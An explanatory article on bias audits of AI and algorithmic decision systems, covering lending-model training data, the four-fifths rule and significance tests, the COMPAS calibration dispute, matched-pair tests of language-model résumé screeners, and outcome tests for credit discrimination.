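# Bias audits of AI systems and what they can establish about training data

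## What a bias audit is and what it is asked to show

A bias audit is a systematic check of whether an AI system treats groups of people unequally, for instance men and women, or Black and White applicants. Auditors have checked software that screens job candidates, prices loans, predicts reoffending and allocates health care. Some laws now require these audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a 2021 New York City law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool approves or recommends, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

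Besides a ratio, people usually want an audit to show whether the company did something wrong, and often whether the fault lay in the system's training data. Whether an audit can show this depends on how the system makes decisions. Lending is a good example because US bank supervisors have published plain descriptions of the steps involved.

### From old loans to a new decision

Suppose a lender refinances student loans and wants a model to sort its applicants. It starts with records of past borrowers and of people it turned away. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in a manual for bank examiners from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, gives the normal minimum as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. "Good" and "bad" are labels, the recorded answers that the model will learn to reproduce, and the lender must define them. For low-risk customers, banks normally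 count an account as bad once payment is 90 days late or the bank has written off the debt, but definitions vary. The rejected applicants have no label because they never received the loan, so the modeller guesses how they would have paid, a step called reject inferencing.

Records and labels together make up the training data. Each record also contains features, which are facts that the lender knows when the application comes in: income, current debts, time in the job, past late payments. Credit files yield hundreds of possible features, of which a typical scoring model keeps eight to fifteen, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). US law keeps race and sex off the list. Training then means finding the weights that best separate the good accounts from the bad. In the traditional method, logistic regression, the model has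 the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the probability that the borrower repays, the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. The lender converts the result into a score on a convenient scale. Many newer lenders use machine-learning methods that can take in thousands of features and combine them more freely, but these too turn an application into an estimate of risk. Either way, the modeller should test the result on accounts held back from training.

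The lender turns a score into a decision by picking a cutoff, say 650, and lending to applicants at or above it. A lower cutoff brings in more customers and more losses, and each lender chooses the balance that suits its business. Staff may override the score in either direction, and separate rules may reject an applicant before the model runs.

In its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest Operations, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that until 2018 underwriters could depart from the lender's model on approval and price, with no written policy for exceptions and no practice of recording them. It also alleged that until June 2023 a "knockout rule" turned away anyone without at least a green card. Earnest denies the allegations. It settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million.

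### Faults in the training data

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, object to the phrase "biased data" because it groups together problems that need different fixes. They imagine two engineers, one of whom has built a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable for jobs. He also collects more records of women, but his model does not improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave the candidates, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

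The student lender, like the smile detector, could have too few records of some group. If 5% of its past borrowers come from that group, the model has few examples of the group to learn from, even if 5% matches the group's share of the population. Past refusals make this worse. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that lenders often build their models on accepted applicants alone, because they cannot observe repayment by anyone else, and then apply the models to all applicants.

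The training data could also contain labels that record past prejudice. A lender that trains on "approved" and "denied" teaches the model the habits of its old loan officers. Massachusetts alleged something similar, that Earnest designed a later model, in part or in whole, to replicate earlier decisions that the attorney general's office considered arbitrary and unfair. The office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), describes models trained on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". A label of "repaid" can also be misleading, though it seems safer because it records what the borrower did. If the files show one group repaying less often than another, the gap may be real, or the lender may have recorded some payments wrongly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes historical bias, a dependence on group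 membership that in principle should not exist, from measurement bias, and says the analyst's choice between them depends on what they assume about equality between the groups. Even a correct label can reflect past unfairness, since a borrower whom an earlier lender overcharged had more to repay and was more likely to fall behind.

Proxies, which are features that carry information about group membership without naming it, are harder to keep out. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave weight to the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often borrowers from a given college default. It does not measure the applicant's own repayment record. The Attorney General's Office alleged that using it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Deleting one such variable may not help much, because others can stand in for it. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*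 (2026) cites research in which flexible mortgage models inferred race and gender from the remaining variables after the modellers had excluded both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same problem with an Amazon hiring tool, which used other proxies after the gendered terms were removed.

Finally, the records may be less accurate or less informative for one group than for another. Some of this comes from clerical errors. If a bank fails to report a card's credit limit, the scoring model may use the highest past balance instead, which makes the customer look closer to the limit than they are and can lower their score. The larger problem is thin files, which are credit histories with few loans or only a few years of borrowing. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to data on property, mortgages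 and demographics, and found that a widely used score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. A lender who can't tell the sound applicants in a group from the risky ones has to treat them all as roughly average, and if average is below the cutoff, the sound applicants are rejected too.

Their study is unusually useful here because they tried to repair the model first. They trained separate models for each group and gave the disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but neither change helped much. Differences in what the files contained explained about half of the gap in predictive power. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. That figure depends on the assumptions of their market model, but the failed repairs are fairly direct evidence that the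 problem was in the records.

### Causes outside the data

A lender with excellent records can still produce unequal decisions, partly because of the algorithm it uses. The same training data can yield many different models, depending on the type of model and the settings the developer picks, and Cen and Alur note that these may differ widely in fairness as well as accuracy. The best-known evidence from lending is a 2022 study of US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), the study found that machine learning improved prediction and expanded credit overall but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. The algorithm may not be the only cause, since *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes part of the effect to the richer features that such models use, some of which may be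 proxies for race.

The lender also chooses the target, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Our student lender might count a borrower as bad at 30 days late or at 90. People with irregular incomes who pay late but in full would do much worse under the 30-day definition, even though every date in the files is correct. Ordinary validation won't catch a badly chosen target, because it checks only how well the model predicts that target.

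The cutoff can change an audit's result even when the model and its training data stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. With the cutoff at 650, the lender approves 600 from one group and 420 from the other, for an impact ratio of 0.70, and fails the four-fifths rule. With the cutoff at 600, it approves 850 and 750, for a ratio of 0.88, and passes. *A Rank Graduation metric* argues more generally that most fairness measures assess a model together with a decision rule, and that the rule may reflect only how much risk the lender is willing to take.

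The remaining cause is how the model is used. A model built on one population may be applied to another, as when a lender uses a model made for low-risk borrowers on high-risk ones. Staff may override scores more readily for some applicants than for others. The alleged knockout rule at Earnest was written by a person, not learned from training data, and it applied before anyone had considered whether the applicant could repay.

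### Three questions in one

So when someone asks whether the student lender's system "is biased", there are at least three things they could mean:

- **Do decisions differ by group?** In the example they do, by 60% to 42%. This is a matter of counting, though the count needs decent data. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, describe group parity metrics, the family of measures to which the impact ratio belongs, as answers to this kind of question.
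- **Is the difference wrongful?** The ratio can't settle that. Under US lending law a lender may defend a disparity by showing that creditworthiness accounts for it. Someone who thinks the law too lenient might still object, on the ground that the difference in creditworthiness is itself a product of past discrimination. That is a dispute about values, and better measurement won't end it.
- **Did the training data cause it?** This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise: if the lender had trained the same kind of model on better records, and kept the target, the cutoff and the staff as they were, would the gap have shrunk?

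A bias audit may be asked whether outcomes differ between groups, whether the treatment is fair or lawful, and whether a model is responsible. The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A gap in outcomes can be real and still lawful. A lender can approve two groups at equal rates and still charge one of them more than its risk warrants. A knockout rule, which rejects any applicant who fails a single requirement, can be unlawful even when no model is involved.

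Even with unusually good data, an audit can find a disparity and trace it to a model's risk estimates without establishing why those estimates are wrong. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 personal loans from a large US online lending platform, with the repayments and every feature that the platform's model used. They argue that approval ratios have limited value as evidence because a low approval rate may simply reflect lower creditworthiness. They therefore compared what the loans earned, and concluded that the platform's prices had favoured Black borrowers and men relative to their actual risk. They traced this at least in part to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women, though they had to train a substitute model on the same features because the platform withheld its own risk score. They could not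 say why the estimates were off. The features that the law permits may leave out something relevant, such as whether a borrower has family who can help in a bad month, but the researchers call this one of many possible explanations.

### Who audits, and what they get to see

Cen and Alur classify auditors by their relationship to the company being audited. Internal auditors work for the company. External auditors, more clearly called "contracted" auditors, are outsiders the company hires under a contract that usually sets the scope of the work. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists, academics or non-profits, are independent because the company neither employs nor hires them. Zaccour and colleagues call these three kinds first-, second- and third-party auditors. The New York law uses "independent" differently. It requires an "independent auditor", whom Cen and Alur class as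 external, meaning hired by the company.

For access, the usual vocabulary comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor can do | At the student lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Send in invented applications and read the results |
| Grey-box | See some internal information as well | See the estimated risk behind each yes or no |
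| White-box | See the model's parameters and internal computations | Read the weight on every feature |
| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Open the old loan files and check how the lender defined "bad" |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels rather than above them. An auditor might have the complete model without seeing any loan files, or see all the files without ever running the model. Usage varies slightly; Cen and Alur, for example, include source code and the training procedure in "white-box" access, but typically not the training data. Many auditors have less than black-box access. They get a spreadsheet of past decisions, or only the totals for each group, and cannot query the system themselves.

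People disagree about what auditors should ask for. Some favor outcome testing, which examines a system's decisions or their consequences without considering how the company built it. Cen and Alur lean this way. They want auditors to have at least black-box access because it provides evidence about the system the company actually uses, whereas the same data could have produced many others. They accept that some audits need more access. Advocates of data inspection prefer to examine training data, labels and documentation directly. They argue that an outcome ratio doesn't identify a fault to repair, and that an auditor can find a bad label or a proxy before a lender has refused anyone. Others would secure access and verification first, since both methods are limited by what the company provides. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box and outside-the-box access, with safeguards against leaks,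 partly because auditors with the data can trace a problem to its source.

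## The case for judging a system by its decisions

Advocates of outcome testing focus on the applicant who is turned away. The student lender might refuse her because of a bad label, a proxy, a high cutoff or a loan officer's override. She goes without the loan in every case, and a test of the lender's decisions can detect the effects of all four causes. Someone who reads only the old loan files will miss the cutoff and the override. The files can also make the system look more biased than it is, since lopsided records do little harm if the model gives the affected features almost no weight.

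Consequences have mattered in US employment law since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Under this theory, called disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately.

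There are practical arguments as well. The arithmetic is the same for a logistic regression, a language model or a panel of managers, so an employer can compare a new tool with the process it replaces. The method also stays valid when the training data change. If a vendor retrains its model in March, the auditor runs the same test on the decisions made in April, whereas an inspection of the previous year's files describes a model that nobody uses any more. (The old test result is out of date too, but repeating a count is cheap.)

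The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has given this position some official support. Its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) concludes that input and output data "may be enough" to determine whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. The agency hedged because it thinks the necessary access depends on the question, and it points out that testing loan recommendations might require personal data about the applicants. Someone testing outcomes needs less from the company than someone inspecting the training data, but still needs to know who applied, what happened to them and which group they belonged to.

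NTIA equates input and output data with black-box access, but the two permit different tests. An auditor can count outcomes in a file of past decisions, but needs permission to submit new applications in order to run experiments. Cen and Alur treat that permission as the minimum level of access.

### Counting who gets selected

The simplest count is the selection rate. US agencies have had a standard for it, the four-fifths rule, since 1978, when four of them adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule appears in *Information on impact* (2010), a section of the Guidelines as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination.

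Suppose an employer's screening tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which just passes, because the rule applies only to ratios below four-fifths. One fewer woman and the tool would fail. So the auditor also needs to know how easily a gap of this size could arise by chance, and the usual method is the pooled two-proportion z-test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use it alongside the impact ratio in their study of the hiring-software vendor pymetrics. The formula is

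z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the gap. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, only about 5% of the time.

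In the example, the tool selected 90 of 200 people, so p̂ is 0.45. The denominator is about 0.070, and z is 0.10 / 0.070, or about 1.4. Chance would produce a gap at least this wide roughly 16% of the time, so the evidence is weak. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and the tool selected them at the same rates as before, the ratio would still be 0.8, but z would rise to about 4.5. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times.

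The ratio measures the size of a gap and z measures the strength of the evidence for it, and they can easily disagree:

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 |

An employer with ten applicants in each group can fail the four-fifths rule over a difference of two hires. An employer with 10,000 in each group can pass comfortably and still have a statistically significant gap, which may or may not matter in practice. Researchers disagree about whether to rely mainly on the ratio of selection rates or on a significance test. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio because even minor differences become significant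 in samples of thousands. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) rejects the rule as a test statistic and favours significance tests such as chi-squared, which for two groups is equivalent to the z-test above (the statistic is z squared). It also objects that fairness researchers have treated one threshold as if it were the entire legal doctrine.

The Guidelines allow more judgment than their reputation suggests. A gap smaller than the four-fifths threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive made the applicant pool unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider data from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere.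 They may also infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep records if the employer has too few members of the group in the job.

A ratio also depends on which decision the auditor counts. Say a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, for a ratio of 0.70, and interviewers then hire 20% of the remaining men and 28% of the remaining women. Overall, 10% of the men and 9.8% of the women get jobs. Under what the EEOC calls the "bottom line" approach, the agencies would not usually pursue the tool, because the whole process shows no adverse impact, although the women the tool rejected might still object.

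Counting rejections instead of selections can also change how large a disparity appears. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 95% of another has an impact ratio of 0.96, but it rejects the second group five times as often. Both figures are correct, and an auditor who reports the underlying rates with the ratio lets readers see both.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that employers who face liability for unequal outcomes will base decisions on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters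 had done better. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparity.

The opinion acknowledges that the Guidelines are still in effect. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment statute, or remove private or state-law claims. The EEOC put rescinding the Guidelines on its agenda the next month, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

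The worry about quotas is a serious objection to punishing employers on the basis of a ratio alone, but a weaker objection to using the ratio to decide where to look. Even under the Guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is valid, for instance that its scores predict job performance. The demand for a specific cause is easier to meet for a screening tool than for a whole hiring process, because an auditor can count the tool's recommendations separately. This identifies the tool as the source of a gap at that stage, but not what inside the tool produced the gap.

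### Errors, calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. If two groups differ in how often they repay or reoffend, an accurate system will select them at different rates. An auditor who can see what happened afterwards can compare the groups' error rates instead, but has to choose which type of error to compare. The standard example is the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

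Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica (2016), in *Machine Bias*, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They had no access to the vendor's formula. They used public records to see who faced new charges within two years, and grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Their published analysis gives these figures:

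| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the top two rows. The top row gives the false positive rate. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled higher risk. The middle row gives the false negative rate, which shows that White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to have been labelled lower risk.

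The vendor, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had made the wrong comparison. A judge sees a label and wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and the bottom row shows that people labeled higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Calibration applies the same standard to a full range of scores. Among people with a score of 7, for example, the same share should reoffend in each group.

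Both sides calculated correctly. The two standards conflict because the groups had different base rates, the share of each group that reoffended. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) gives these as 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for White defendants in a filtered version of the data. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and a score meets Northpointe's standard exactly, so 60% of those labelled higher risk in each group reoffend. Suppose the score also labels 65% of the reoffenders in each group higher risk.

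In the first group, 523 people reoffend and the score labels 340 of them. Those 340 must be 60% of everyone with the label, so about 567 people have it. That means about 227 of the 477 people who do not reoffend are labeled, a false positive rate of 48%. In the second group, 391 people reoffend and the score labels 254 of them, along with about 169 of the 609 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 28%. The rates differ this much even though the score is equally reliable and equally sensitive for both groups.

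Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship in one line:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, v the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders who are not labelled higher risk. Reoffenders with the label make up p(1 − m) of the group. Dividing by v gives the share of the group with the label, and multiplying that by 1 − v gives the share who have the label but did not reoffend. Dividing by 1 − p then gives the false positive rate. If v and m are the same for two groups and p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless everyone with the label reoffends or no reoffender has it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with many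 levels, where the exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

An auditor can't establish that a score like COMPAS is fair by every reasonable standard, and a company can nearly always find a standard that its score meets. It therefore matters a good deal whether the auditor picked the standard before seeing the results. ProPublica's choice of standard has such appeal because, when the decision is whether to detain someone, a false positive is a person jailed for no reason. But a score that means different things for different groups is close to useless to someone who has to interpret it.

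The dispute also shows how much an outsider can do with public records alone. But "reoffended" meant new charges, and the police do not catch everyone. If they watch one neighbourhood more closely, the recorded base rates will differ even where behaviour doesn't, and so will every figure in the table. Error rates are only as accurate as the labels used for the true outcomes. Those labels are often missing for the very people who matter, such as a lender's rejected applicants. Economists approach this problem by comparing how approved borrowers fare.

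### Changing only the name

A matched-pair test does not need a true label. The auditor submits applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name. If the decisions differ systematically, the sign caused the difference, whatever the applicants' real merits.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known test of this kind on human employers. They answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. For most advertisements they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and in each pair they randomly gave one a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, about 50% more often than the 6.45% for those with Black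 names. A stronger résumé raised callbacks substantially for White names and much less for Black names.

Later work found a smaller average gap. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment that sent some 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The studies covered different employers, jobs and decades, so the smaller figure doesn't prove that discrimination has declined.

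Software is easier to audit than recruiters are, because an auditor can submit both versions of a résumé to the same model thousands of times without taking up anyone's workday. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers fourteen language models for race and thirteen for gender. It reports a "callback gap", which is the percentage of White-named résumés that get a yes minus the percentage of Black-named ones that do.

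Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés, and the model accepts 500 White-named versions and 486 Black-named ones, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. Treating the versions as two separate groups gives a z of only 0.6. Suppose also that the model decided 950 of the pairs the same way, accepted only the White-named version in 32, and accepted only the Black-named version in 18. McNemar's test uses only those 50 disagreements and gives a z of (32 − 18) / √50, or about 2.0, which is statistically significant. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation between résumés, which was most of the noise.

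### Language models as résumé screeners

Results for language models conflict, even on which groups the models favour. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put names on more than 500 real résumés and matched them to a similar number of job descriptions. They used three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the statistical tests and female-associated names in only 11%.

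In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chat models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than comparable men, and Black men lower than comparable White men. The differences were small, and at a plausible cutoff they would change the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

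In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two candidates for jobs in 70 occupations. He submitted each pair of résumés twice, swapping the male and female names. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but when they rated résumés one at a time, the advantage for women was negligible. A forced choice between equally qualified candidates turns even a very slight preference into a decision, and most real applicants are not equally qualified. The models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, by a wider margin than they favoured women.

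Some of the conflict arises because the researchers used different models and gave them different tasks, whether matching texts by similarity, giving a score or picking a winner. The wording around the résumé can also matter a great deal. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts under which instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work. They then added details a real employer would include, such as a company name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to be selective. Both commercial and open models then showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men.

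If adding a paragraph about company culture to the prompt can open a gap, then a clean result with one employer's prompt is little evidence of how the same model will behave with another's. This makes it hard to certify a model apart from its prompt. It is also a reason to favor testing outcomes over inspecting training data, since the training data were the same in both conditions.

Researchers have recently tried to make matched-pair tests easy enough to repeat whenever a company retrains its system. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe one such test in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). They had language models write 100 neutral résumés and then insert signals of gender, age, place of residence, language and disability one at a time. An embedding model ranked the candidates for five jobs.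 Candidates' scores and their places on the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every signal. Two other measures, of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how good the ranking was, gave borderline results.

At least one of those borderline results came from the neutral résumés, which had no demographic signal to cause it. The researchers checked nine measures on ten versions of the résumés, and some of those 90 results will look odd by chance, so they corrected for multiple testing. The study demonstrates the method on a small set of invented candidates, with a ranking model chosen to represent commercial ones, so it is reasonable evidence that the method runs but weak evidence about what happens to people who apply through a staffing company.

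### From invented résumés to real applicants

The main weakness of a matched-pair test is that it misses bias caused by the details it holds constant. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, as Yashwant and colleagues recount, learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". If testers put a man's name and then a woman's name on a résumé that lists a women's chess club, the tool would mark down both versions equally and the test would record no gap. Women would still lose out because the word appears mostly on their résumés, so the tool could pass the name test and still have a very low impact ratio.

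Conversely, a model that reacts strongly to names does no harm through them if the employer removes names before scoring. A name is also not a pure signal of race or gender, since it may suggest age, class or country of birth.

When a language model writes the résumés, it may change more than it was told to. The version that mentions a disability may also sound slightly less accomplished, and the auditor then measures the difference in writing. Yashwant and colleagues deal with this by writing the neutral résumé first and adding the signal in a separate step. A model may also rate text in its own style more highly, so they recommend using a model from one family to write and a model from another to judge.

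Human review usually follows a model's recommendation, but it can't be assumed to cancel the model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people screened candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when the recommendations weren't biased, but followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Recruiters with more at stake might resist more.

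An audit can get closer to real use by starting with real applicants and changing only the signals of group membership. Barach proposes doing this for every decision. The method scores the candidate, replaces the protected attributes and their close proxies with the values of the favoured group, scores the candidate again, and flags the decision if it changes. This requires only the ability to query the system, and it identifies individual cases, which an impact ratio cannot do. One test used the Adult dataset of US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for being hired. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest uncovered 55% of the rejections that the change would have turned into acceptances, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

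That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the "harmed" candidates are defined as those whose decisions flip when the method makes its change. The auditor must also decide in advance which features are proxies and which are merit. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the impact ratio improved substantially but did not reach parity, because features on the merit list, including education and weekly working hours, still carried information about group membership.

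## Testing credit decisions by who repays

An auditor running a test like Barach's has to decide in advance which features count as merit. A lender's auditor can check that decision against whether borrowers later repay or default. The economist Gary Becker built a test of discrimination on this idea in 1957 and defended it again in 1993. Economists call it the outcome test, but it is much narrower than outcome testing in general. It is a success-rate test, which compares how the approved members of each group later fare.

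A lender prejudiced against one group will still lend to that group's safest members, since it wants the profit, but it will refuse some people it would have accepted from another group. The weakest borrower it approves from the disfavoured group will therefore be a better risk than the weakest it approves from the favoured one. If these marginal borrowers repay more often in the disfavoured group, the lender has probably applied a double standard.

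Becker's test became popular partly because the auditor needs only each borrower's group and repayment record. The usual alternative is to compare approval rates after adjusting for factors such as income and credit score. Gaebler and Goel (2024) explain in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that this comparison can mislead if the lender knew something relevant that the auditor doesn't.

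### Why average repayment misleads

Loan files don't mark which borrowers were marginal, so auditors usually compare the average repayment rates of all approved borrowers in each group. This comparison can show bias where there is none or miss bias that exists. For example, two lenders might each have applicants from groups A and B. In each group, half the applicants have the first chance of repaying shown below and half have the second.

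| | Chances of repaying | Cutoff | Approved | Approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1, group A | 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.80 | All | 90% |
| Lender 1, group B | 0.85 and 0.70 | 0.80 | Half | 85% |
| Lender 2, group A | 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.80 | All | 90% |
| Lender 2, group B | 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.90 | Half | 90% |

Lender 1 uses the same cutoff for everyone. Its group A borrowers repay more often, so a comparison of average repayment rates wrongly suggests that it is harder on group A. Lender 2 accepts an applicant with a 0.85 chance of repaying if she belongs to group A and refuses her if she belongs to group B. That is the double standard Becker meant, but the test doesn't detect it because the average repayment rates are equal. The impact ratio doesn't distinguish the lenders either, since it is 0.50 at both.

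Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A group's average includes borrowers who cleared the cutoff easily, and the number of such borrowers depends on the group members' finances as well as on the lender's rule.

### Ways around the problem

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) addressed this problem by introducing a "threshold test" that estimates the cutoffs themselves, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. A search corresponds to a loan, and finding contraband corresponds to repayment. The test assumes that the chances of carrying contraband within each group follow a curve of a certain general shape, then finds the curves and cutoffs that best reproduce the observed search rates and success rates. The results indicated that comparing averages can mislead in practice as well as in theory.

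However, many combinations of curve and cutoff can fit the same data. At Lender 1, any cutoff between 0.70 and 0.85 would have approved the same half of group B, and 85% of them would have repaid. The choice among these combinations therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and Gaebler and Goel point out that the estimates are sensitive to that assumption.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) also objects that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to run, and favours a risk-adjusted comparison. The auditor uses past loans to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from everything the lender knew, then compares the groups' approval rates among applicants with the same estimated chance. At an estimated chance of 0.85, Lender 1 approves everyone from both groups, while Lender 2 approves everyone from group A and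 nobody from group B, so the comparison flags only Lender 2.

This test adjusts only for risk, while an ordinary regression might adjust for every feature the lender used, including ones it shouldn't have used. If a lender marks applicants down for their college's default rate, and the auditor compares only applicants from colleges with similar default rates, the results won't show the harm. This problem is called included-variable bias. Adjusting for risk alone avoids it because the college's default rate then counts only as far as it predicts repayment. But the auditor needs detailed individual records and a good estimate of risk.

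Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler approach that combines the two crude tests. They find evidence of discrimination against a group only if its members are approved less often and those approved repay more often. Suppose a lender uses one cutoff for everybody. If group B's applicants are generally weaker, those it approves will repay less often on average, so the repayment test won't indicate discrimination against B. If group B's applicants are generally stronger, they will be approved more often, so the approval test won't indicate it either. If both tests indicate discrimination against B, then, the lender must have set a higher bar for B.

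To make "generally weaker" precise, the proof assumes that one group's share of the applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment increases. This is roughly true when the lender can judge both groups equally well. When it isn't true, the combined test can wrongly indicate discrimination. In an example constructed in the paper, a lender applies the same 50% cutoff to both groups and approves 50% of one, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption against data on online loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that it held approximately. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

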